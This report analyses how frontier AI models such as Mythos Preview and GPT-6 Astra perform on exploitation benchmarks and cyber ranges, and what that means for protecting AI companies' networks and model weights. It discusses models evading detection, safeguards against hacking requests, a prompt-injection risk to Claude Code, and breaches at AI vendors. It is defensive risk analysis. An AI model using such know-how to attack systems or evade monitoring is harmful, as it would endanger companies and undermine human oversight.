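Mythos Preview completed all the steps for 21 of the 41 flaws, with up to six attempts at each. No other model did so for any flaw in the same set-up, though one did for two flaws with the help of proprietary software. V8's own sandbox was switched on, which makes the result more relevant to real attacks. Even the top score is equivalent to control of one browser tab, and an attacker would need further exploits to take over the laptop. Anthropic ran its own models in this test, and ExploitBench's creators checked the records.

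A larger test, ExploitGym, gave models two hours for each of 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The testers had switched off some standard protections, which made the task easier. But ExploitGym also estimates that an attacker could use only 60% to 70% of the flaws to run code at all. On that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited about 25% to 29% of the flaws that could be exploited.

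### How much of this was new

The security firm AISLE tested small open models on two of the flaws published as Mythos Preview's finds, one in the FreeBSD operating system and the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. It showed eight models the relevant code, explained what the code did, and hinted at the kind of mistake to look for. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw. Only one fully recognised the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another partly recognised it.

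Critics replied that spotting a flaw in code the model has been shown is easier than finding that code among the millions of lines in an operating system. Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, tested this objection by giving models the whole file that contained each flaw and asking them, without hints, to find vulnerabilities. None of the models, which included Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, found either flaw. Most attempts still failed when Semgrep pointed the models to the right function.

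AISLE answered that ordinary software can do the narrowing down. In a follow-up, it used such software with cheap models and found the FreeBSD flaw again, but it did not report the same success with the OpenBSD flaw. AISLE sells a flaw-finding product, so it benefits if people believe that good software around a cheap model is enough. Its original test is good evidence that small models can understand some serious flaws, but weak evidence that they could have found them unaided. Models in that test only had to reason about exploits, and AISLE accepted that building working ones might take a model as strong as Mythos Preview.

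Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses finding flaws separately from exploiting them. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Sceptics who had seen no difference between the two models had relied on results from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks where both models already scored close to the maximum.

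Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. Companies with access to the model reported many more flaws than before, but they also searched harder, with up to $100 million in free use from Anthropic. The model reported five flaws in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and the maintainers confirmed one, of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the AI tools the project already used. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier tools had found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find.

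After curl's maintainers fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview found, AISLE searched the new version with its own system and found six more. An AI company that searches its software once with its best model could also miss some, so it should probably use several tools that work in different ways.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This helps a company whose engineers have to read every report. The model improved more at exploiting flaws, which matters more to attackers because they need a working exploit, while a company can fix a flaw without one. A working exploit can still help defenders by persuading a slow supplier that a flaw is real.

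### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI grades dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the next grade, Critical, for its upcoming model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, the first model to do so.

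Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity and turn them into working exploits, without human help, in many hardened systems that people depend on. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The definition sets no number for "many" and no test for "hardened", so the rating depends on OpenAI's judgement.

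Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, less than four months after Mythos Preview had fully exploited about half the flaws in it. The flaws were public, and Astra might have seen them or their solutions in training, so OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra exploited these to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens.

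*GPT-6 Astra*, on the website noze, gives Astra's score on the newer set as 39.0%. If that is right, ExploitBench considerably overstated how well the model would do against new flaws, though the newer flaws may also have been harder. OpenAI had supplied the flaws to exploit, but during the test Astra also found two zero-days itself and used them in an exploit chain. A company that had installed every available patch would still have been vulnerable to those two.

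OpenAI also had experts lead tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra found previously unknown flaws and built a complete attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user administrator rights. An attacker on an AI company's network would need both abilities to get from a web page to an employee's laptop and then take control of it. In its announcement, OpenAI did not name the products or say how many attempts Astra needed or how much the experts contributed. The tests show that such attacks are possible, but not how often Astra would succeed on its own.

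Irregular, an outside security company, reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on tests the company ran in cooperation with OpenAI. One of the tests, FrontierCyber, uses real, current software and devices with no planted flaws.

| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
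| Total solved, of 226 | 34 | 86 |

Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Irregular had grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, so its predictions apparently didn't match how hard the challenges were for this model. A company would have the same trouble predicting which of its systems an AI attacker could break.

Astra's finds included a zero-day in a widely used open-source database. The flaw affected releases including the latest, and let anyone who could reach the server over the network run commands on it. Astra also exploited a browser's JavaScript engine, but with the browser's sandbox switched off. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

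This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular may use a stricter definition of "fully hardened", or the experts in OpenAI's tests may have helped the model past obstacles it would not have overcome alone. An AI company should worry in either case, because a capable state can also supply experts.

### The Zero Energy range

A model that can exploit single programs may still fail on a network, where it has to choose its own targets and combine what it learns over many hours. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has been testing this with cyber ranges. Its earlier ranges were small networks with no active defenders. The model started with access, and the designers had planted a path to the goal. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed two of these ranges, The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

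The AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted its next range, Zero Energy, to be a network that it did not know how to break into. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a company network with no intentionally planted route to compromise. AISI worked on it for five months with the American security firm SpecterOps. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal.

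The imaginary company does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), its network had separate Microsoft Active Directory systems of accounts and computers for the office, network management and research. Administrators worked from a dedicated machine. The network signed or encrypted its internal traffic, and software on the computers watched for attacks. The model started on a machine with a network connection but no login. The testers told it only its goal, which was to obtain a stored, scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research systems. That would give it control of the Windows computers there.

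| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed theories about how the network's defences worked, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

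GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all twelve runs, which shows that it can break into that network almost every time. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. Because every run was on the same network, the result is much weaker evidence about what share of other hardened networks the model could break into.

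AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the outward-facing servers. The models still had no logins, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after getting past the outer defences. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to run separate tests starting outside and inside the network.

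The misconfigured router weakens the result as evidence that a model can get into a company from the internet. It matters less for what a model can do once inside, and RAND already asks companies at SL3 to assume that an intruder may be there. Real networks also have misconfigured routers. The specialists who designed and reviewed this small network had months to work on it and still missed one.

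Other conditions made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- No security team was watching, and no person or AI system responded to alerts.
- Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored logins, was off because it worked badly on the simulated machines.
- The computers had patches only from before September, although AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

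The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human partner could improve the results. But the findings don't set a minimum for the risk to a real company, which may have defenders and newer patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* includes similar comments from Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who wrote that the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Haigh still thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

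### What this means for an AI company's network

No one appears to have published a test on a replica of an AI company's network. Each existing test covers only part of a theft of model weights.

| Step in a theft | Closest test | What the test lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the company | OpenAI's attack through a hardened browser | An employee who has to open the file; a security team |
| Gain wider access | Zero Energy; OpenAI's operating-system attack | Active defenders; cloud logins |
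| Reach the weights | Zero Energy, up to control of the research computers | Encrypted weights; a narrow interface in front of them |
| Copy them out | None | Terabytes to move; an egress limit |

Zero Energy was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, with mostly Windows targets. An AI company relies heavily on rented cloud computers, container software and clusters of AI chips. Some of its defences are probably better than Zero Energy's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, reports that the company isolated Astra's development more strictly and encrypted saved copies of the model. But an AI company also has thousands more machines and accounts, real employees, outside suppliers and engineers who change the network every day, which give an attacker more possible ways in. It is therefore unclear whether Zero Energy was easier or harder to break into than a frontier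 developer's network would be without its security team.

All three of the range's separate account systems also used the same Microsoft software, the kind of shared component that weakens layered defenses.

The attack's low cost is also a problem for RAND's classes of attacker. RAND gave its weakest class, OC1, a budget of up to $1,000, which would pay for five median runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. The budget alone isn't enough to get those runs, because the public model has safeguards. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitoring would also have many chances to stop an attack that lasts 15 hours.

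Open models would remove this obstacle, and Haigh expected them to gain abilities like Astra's during 2027. Someone who stole Astra's weights could use those abilities without waiting for open models to catch up.

A security team's effect on the result depends on how quickly it notices an intruder and acts. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the team has a 10% chance of catching the attack in each hour. GPT-6 Astra would have about a 1% chance of finishing first at its median time of 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 20% chance at its median of 15.4 hours, and 57% if it matched its fastest time. A faster model is therefore more dangerous to a company that watches closely for intruders, even if it can't break into anything its predecessor couldn't.

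The chance of detection would vary in real attacks, and a model that tried to stay hidden would probably work more slowly. Some evidence suggests that models are still weak at hiding. In narrower tasks, Irregular found that Astra evaded detection 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra was much better at breaking into real systems. For now, an AI company may be more likely to notice a model like Astra than to remove every flaw it could exploit, provided that someone can cut off the model's access within hours, including at night.

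## Counts of flaws found, fixed and exploited

Most publicly known software flaws get a number in the CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international register that helps software makers and researchers refer to the same flaw. The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new entries in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a slightly lower count from the website CVE.ICU of 97,664 by the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI.

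The pace also rose sharply during the year. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of such statistics, had 57,883 entries for the first eight months. If its figures are comparable with CVE.ICU's, about 40,000 more followed in the next two and a half months, or about 16,000 a month. January's figure was 5,045, according to Google data in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). In June, FIRST, an international association of security teams, still expected only about 66,000 for the whole year.

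Attackers use few of these flaws. Between January and mid-November, VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue of those with evidence of real attacks. That is about 1.4% of the year's new entries, a share VulnCheck describes as stable.

### Record months at Microsoft and the browser makers

Microsoft fixed 163 new flaws in April 2026, 138 in May and 208 in June, according to ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026). It then fixed 621 in July, 398 in August, 972 in September and 1,415 in October. The October batch was larger than Microsoft's total for all of 2020, its previous record year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft credits language models for the volume. Its search system, MDASH, uses several models and more than a hundred specialised AI agents to find suspicious code, examine it and check whether an attacker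 could exploit it.

Attackers were using only one of the October flaws when Microsoft published the fixes. By then, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws in 2026, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its catalogue of exploited flaws that year. But installing 1,400 fixes takes work, because security teams often test updates first in case they break other programs. Krebs on Security reported that the large batches were putting extra strain on these teams.

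Browser makers had similar records. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Most of the 271 were probably already there during the earlier search, which suggests that a search with one good model can miss hundreds of flaws that the next one finds. Google fixed 433 flaws in a July update to Chrome, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. It had found 401 of the 433 itself, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026).

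AI companies benefit from these fixes because a browser is one of the easiest ways for an attacker to get into an employee's laptop. But much of the software on the companies' servers comes from smaller projects, whose maintainers find it harder to fix flaws as fast as they are found.

### Project Glasswing and its ledger

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives defenders early access to Mythos-class models, which they use to search their own software for flaws. The first partners got Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June. After one month, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or Anthropic considered high or critical in severity. Outsiders can't see how many of these the partners have fixed.

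Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, and this part of the work is public. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of its progress and a ledger with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. An entry starts as a cryptographic fingerprint, and Anthropic adds the details when the period for private repair ends. These were the dashboard's figures on 2 November:

| Stage | Number of findings |
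|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers responded to | 3,635 |
| Findings that maintainers fixed | 629 |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a much harsher verdict that VulnCheck reached from the ledger. Of 7,349 entries, VulnCheck counted 217 marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The rest were duplicates (1,654), withdrawn reports (419) and flaws that Anthropic had not yet reported (193).

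The two counts of fixes differ because VulnCheck used the ledger's "fixed" label, while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the figures and found each accurate within its limits. The choice of count also affects the trend, since VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between September and November, while Anthropic's total rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period.

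VulnCheck's 217 fixes are 0.6% of all the possible flaws, while Anthropic's 629 fixes are 12% of the flaws it reported. The 12% is the fairer measure of the maintainers' work, since they can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. But for an AI company that runs the software, an unreported flaw is at least as dangerous as a reported one.

Both Anthropic and VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, have a commercial interest in this debate. VulnCheck's strongest criticism is about the quality of the findings. Anthropic's dashboard gives a "true positive" rate of 94.2%, but this covers only the findings reviewed by outside firms, about a sixth of the total. It also includes flaws that were already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, examined 34 reports from a later batch than the five described earlier. He judged that 19 were not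 vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and had not decided on the other nine.

Maintainers also rate the flaws as less serious than the model does. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the published findings both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. The outside firms that Anthropic hired agreed with Claude much more often, giving exactly the same rating in 88% of cases. Maintainers may know that an attacker can't easily reach the flawed code, but they may also have reason to play down flaws in their own work.

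Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger, a higher share than either of the 2017 estimates of how often two searchers find the same flaw. But their number rose from two to over 1,600 in two months, so Anthropic probably cleaned up its records in bulk, and some entries may repeat its own findings. Most of this overlap would also be with other defenders rather than with attackers.

### Why fixes take longer than finds

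A model can produce a possible flaw in minutes, but people then have to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and write a report. Anthropic says this review limits how fast it can report flaws. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Some of the others will be duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that it is holding back many real flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review, in some cases because they had asked for everything. This shortens Anthropic's queue by moving the checking to the maintainers.

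Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reporting of flaws. In May, Anthropic wrote that a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such flaws it had reported. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slowest repairs and will rise as more flaws are patched.

Anthropic gave two other reasons for the low number of fixes in May. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most were still early in that period. Some also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for the fixes itself. By November, the first reason was weaker for flaws reported before August, because the usual 90 days had passed, but Anthropic had sent more than half of its reports since early September.

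Companies that fix their own code can work much faster. Claude Security is a tool that searches a customer's code and proposes fixes. In three weeks, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. They didn't have to persuade anyone outside their companies that the flaws were real, and AI companies fixing their own code don't have to either.

Money may help get more flaws fixed, depending on how Anthropic spends it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* mentions $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and $35 million in Claude credits. Credits can pay for draft patches and automated checks, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept a change.

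Some projects have responded by handling less of the work in private. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so that more people can help. More than 90% of the reports it received in recent years were below high severity. Attackers can now read about these flaws before curl fixes them. Most are probably useless to attackers on their own, but some might be used in an exploit chain.

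The backlog may also create a new target. Anthropic and the firms that review its findings hold detailed reports on thousands of unfixed flaws. An intruder who copied those reports would get potential zero-days in widely used software. The reports are far smaller than model weights, so a limit on outbound data that slows the theft of terabytes would hardly affect them.

### Flaws in the software AI companies run

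Anthropic says much of its own infrastructure relies on the projects it searches for flaws. Its dashboard lists several flaws in the layers of software between outsiders and the model weights.

| Software | Flaw that Anthropic's models found | Severity | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Two cases where the kernel keeps using memory it has already released | High | Administrator rights from an ordinary account |
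| Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines | A virtual machine can change the size of a shared data queue after the host starts using it | High | A way to write outside the permitted memory on the host |
| runc, which starts containers | A misleading link inside a container's files | Medium | A way to write files on the host machine |

An intruder with control of a researcher's login on a shared Linux machine could have used either kernel flaw to gain administrator access and read any weights there that had no further protection. With this access, the intruder could probably also bypass the narrow interface that RAND recommended if it ran on the same machine.

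Companies use small virtual machines to run code they don't trust, which at an AI company may include code from customers or its own models. An attacker inside one could have used the Firecracker flaw to interfere with the program that confines the machine. The attacker might then have reached other customers' data, though probably only with further exploits. The entry resembles the virtual-machine flaw that Carlini and colleagues described in April.

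To use the runc flaw, an attacker would have to get the company to start a container from a poisoned image (the package of files a container runs from), for example by tampering with an image that engineers download. Writing to the host's files could then let the attacker change what other programs on that machine do, possibly including a training job.

Anthropic's dashboard gives the severity of these flaws but not how long each took to fix. The best available guide is its average fix time of two weeks, which doesn't include any time after the maintainer releases a patch. An AI company still has to install the patch, and a kernel update usually means restarting the machine. These delays add to the exposure period described earlier.

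Outside Glasswing, an AI agent built by Hacktron, the firm that broke into OpenAI, found a flaw in two of BeyondTrust's remote-access products. The flaw let someone run commands without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers use it within four days of its public disclosure and five more groups within seven days. The attackers gained wider privileges and copied data out of their victims' networks. Administrators use such products to control other computers, so an AI company that used one of them would have given the attackers a way into its most sensitive machines.

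Programs that serve models to users are even closer to the weights. Google counted 212 flaws disclosed in 2026 in vLLM, Ollama, LiteLLM and similar software. Nearly a quarter involved interfaces that required no login, or ways to trick a server into sending requests for the attacker. These can let an attacker get past the outer firewall or copy model checkpoints, which are saved versions of the weights. One such flaw could replace several steps of a theft. Google did not say how many of the 212 flaws were found by AI. Frontier developers write much of their own serving software, so it is unclear how many of the flaws affect them.

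By November, none of the flaws Anthropic had named were in GPU drivers, vLLM or package registries, the services from which programs download ready-made components. This is weak evidence that this software is safe, because Anthropic's public search covers only open-source code, chip makers keep some driver code private, and most ledger entries are still just fingerprints. OpenAI's models did use a registry flaw when they broke into other systems.

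### What the counts leave out

When people search harder, they find more flaws, even in software that is no worse than before. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) explains that many open-source projects are only now getting sustained attention. Changes in record-keeping also raise the count. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, and Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that GitHub and VulnCheck have added records for old flaws. rgmoore's *Significant raise of reports* (2026) quotes a participant in a discussion on the Linux news site LWN who suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them. If so, a high count is a sign that software is getting safer, provided that fixes keep pace.

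A recorded flaw may also be useless to an attacker because the affected code is switched off or another protection blocks the attack. ExploitGym estimated the usable share among flaws chosen for a test of exploitation, so the share among all 100,000 is probably lower. AI may be raising that share, though. Google found that half of the flaws it identified as AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. It thinks this is largely because people direct their AI agents at important software.

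Other flaws never get a number. Cloud providers often repair AI-found flaws in their services without requesting one, so there is little public record of flaws in the software that AI companies rent. Flaws in AI companies' own training code and internal tools are also mostly missing from the register, because no outsider uses that software. An AI company could have serious flaws in both its rented and internal software that are not counted in the 100,000.

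The record of attacks is the least complete. A flaw enters a catalogue of exploited flaws only after someone notices an attack, works out how it happened and reports it. A state that uses a zero-day once, against one company, has good reason to hide what it did. Google counted an average of 11 exploited zero-days a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025, but many more could have gone unnoticed. Better monitoring could also explain some of the increase.

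### A steady 1.4% of a doubled total

The number of exploited flaws appears to have grown a little less than the number of recorded flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, or 74 a month. The 1,363 in 2026 average about 130 a month, roughly three quarters more, while the monthly number of recorded flaws more than doubled. Google's stricter count puts the exploited share at only 0.23%, but it also shows a large increase, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

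The figures looked more reassuring earlier in the year. As of July, CISA's catalogue had shown no increase. VulnCheck added nearly 500 flaws to its own catalogue in the first half of the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). If its later total was counted the same way, VulnCheck added more than 860 in the next four and a half months, and its monthly rate rose from about 80 to over 190.

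In the first half of 2026, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. By mid-November, attackers had therefore had little time to exploit many of the flaws published in the autumn. VulnCheck's 1,363 also includes older flaws that attackers first used this year. So the chance that attackers will eventually exploit a flaw published in 2026 could be higher or lower than 1.4%.

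So far, attackers haven't shown a preference for AI-found flaws. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. By November, it had found evidence of attacks on two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, compared with about six at that same rate. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) treats the low count as a reason to doubt Anthropic's warnings. But it could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, which is Glasswing's purpose.

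These percentages are a better guide to ordinary crime than to the theft of weights. A third of the flaws exploited in the first half of the year were in programs for managing websites, and criminals can attack large numbers of those sites. Someone who wants one company's weights will choose whichever flaw works against that company, even if other attackers rarely use it.

Even for ordinary attacks, defenders have more work if the number of recorded flaws grows while the percentage exploited stays the same. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an AI company's software had 2,000 recorded flaws last year and has 4,000 this year. At 1.4%, attackers exploit 28 flaws in the first year and 56 in the second. If the company takes five days to install each fix after attacks begin, its total exposure rises from 140 days to 280. To get back to 140 days, it would have to install each fix in two and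 a half days, while sorting through twice as many flaws to find the ones that matter. CISA's June 2026 directive sets a similar pace for US federal agencies, which in the most serious cases must fix a flaw within three days and check whether an intruder has already used it.

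## Break-ins and leaks at AI companies and their suppliers

Catalogues of exploited flaws rarely name the victims, so incidents that have become public are a better guide to how people get into AI companies. Since 2023 people have obtained AI companies' internal messages, source code and customer data, and have used a restricted model without permission. Most got in through a supplier or found something a company had exposed by mistake. No frontier developer has publicly confirmed that an intruder copied the weights of its leading model.

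### Staff messages, drafts and source code

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's AI designs from staff discussions. *The New York Times* made the break-in public in July 2024 and reported that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI had told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because it believed that the intruder was a private individual who had taken no customer data. The newspaper did not explain how the intruder got in, so the intruder could have used a stolen password or a software flaw. AI probably didn't help much, because models were weak at hacking then.

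An employee who is allowed to open the files can take them without breaking in. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking trade secrets about AI and passing them to two companies in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Anthropic accidentally leaked material twice in March 2026. In the first leak, a misconfigured website system exposed draft files about Claude Mythos. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by an AI model, noted that Anthropic had disclosed no specific test results for Mythos. The leak was therefore of little technical use, but potential thieves could learn from it, more than a week before the announcement, that Anthropic had a model worth stealing.

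The second time, Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Digital Applied, a vendor's blog, reported that copies spread across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours. It warned that attackers could now study how the tool decides which commands to run, then plant instructions in a code repository that make the tool run the attackers' commands. Anthropic itself has reason to worry about such attacks, since Claude now writes a large majority of the code that goes into its products and systems. But the leak may not have added much to the danger, because Claude Code runs on customers' computers and models have become good at working out how a program works without its source code.

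Outsiders found the material in both cases without needing an exploit. The mistake that exposed the drafts counts as a flaw under the broad definition, which includes errors in a system's setup. But a model searching the source code for flaws might have missed it, because it was in a setting.

### From LiteLLM to Mercor

Mercor recruits people to rate and correct the answers of AI models, and its customers include large AI developers. It used LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests to models from different companies. The Tom's Hardware article *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, and that a second group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to break into Mercor, which it had deliberately targeted. The thieves allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including job candidates' profiles.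 Mercor also handled data from AI companies, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor.

Fast patching is a poor defence against a tampered component. If attackers insert their code into an update, the companies that install updates fastest run that code first. An AI company therefore has to check that each update is genuine and still install fixes within days.

Four terabytes, the reported size of the Mercor theft, is in the same range as the weights of a frontier model and would take about nine hours to copy at one gigabit per second. If the figure is right, nobody at Mercor stopped a transfer as large as a theft of weights would require. A frontier developer should be better at stopping one, but the case shows that criminals are willing and able to move that much data.

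Tom's Hardware also repeats an allegation that fake security credentials from a supplier called Delve led to LiteLLM's own breach. If these credentials were false certificates of good practice, they might explain why customers trusted LiteLLM, but not how the intruders got in.

### Two accounts of the Mythos Preview case

On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group belonged to an online forum, and one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group combined that member's login with details from the Mercor breach to locate the model. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) adds that the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. It also reports that unauthorised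 users exploited accounts and API keys (strings that programs use in place of passwords) that vendors shared. The group reportedly built simple websites with the model and avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises a similar-sounding incident from Anthropic's August Risk Report, though the details differ. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of finding out and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data.

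The two accounts probably describe the same case, though neither Anthropic nor the press coverage confirms it. VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment* (2026) dates the start of the access to 7 April, two weeks before Bloomberg's story. In both accounts, the access took place in a vendor's systems and an outsider exposed it. If the cases were separate, two groups of contractors would have reached the same restricted model in the same month, by similar routes, without Anthropic noticing either.

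The differences are also fairly easy to reconcile. A contractor who used a flaw to get a key could have shared the key with friends on a forum, and Bloomberg's source may not have known about the flaw or may have chosen not to mention it. Still, the contractor in Bloomberg's account evaluated models, while those in the Risk Report labelled data. Unless this is just loose wording, the accounts could be about different people.

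If the April and August accounts describe the same break-in, the April coverage reported a contractor's login and a lucky guess but left out an important part, the software flaw. None of the accounts mentions AI help with the break-in.

Anthropic's contractor platforms were poorly supervised in other ways. From May 2025 to April 2026, a wrongly applied setting turned off the filters against biological weapons for about 50,000 contractors and stopped the recording of what the filters would have caught. Getting hired by a vendor takes patience but costs far less than buying a zero-day, and Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors during that time.

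### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, a Californian company with more than 10,000 customers, runs AI models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins within three weeks. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, a well-known criminal group took account and billing information and "secrets", the keys and passwords that programs use to reach one another. Greig does not say how the group got in, so it's unclear whether a software flaw played a part.

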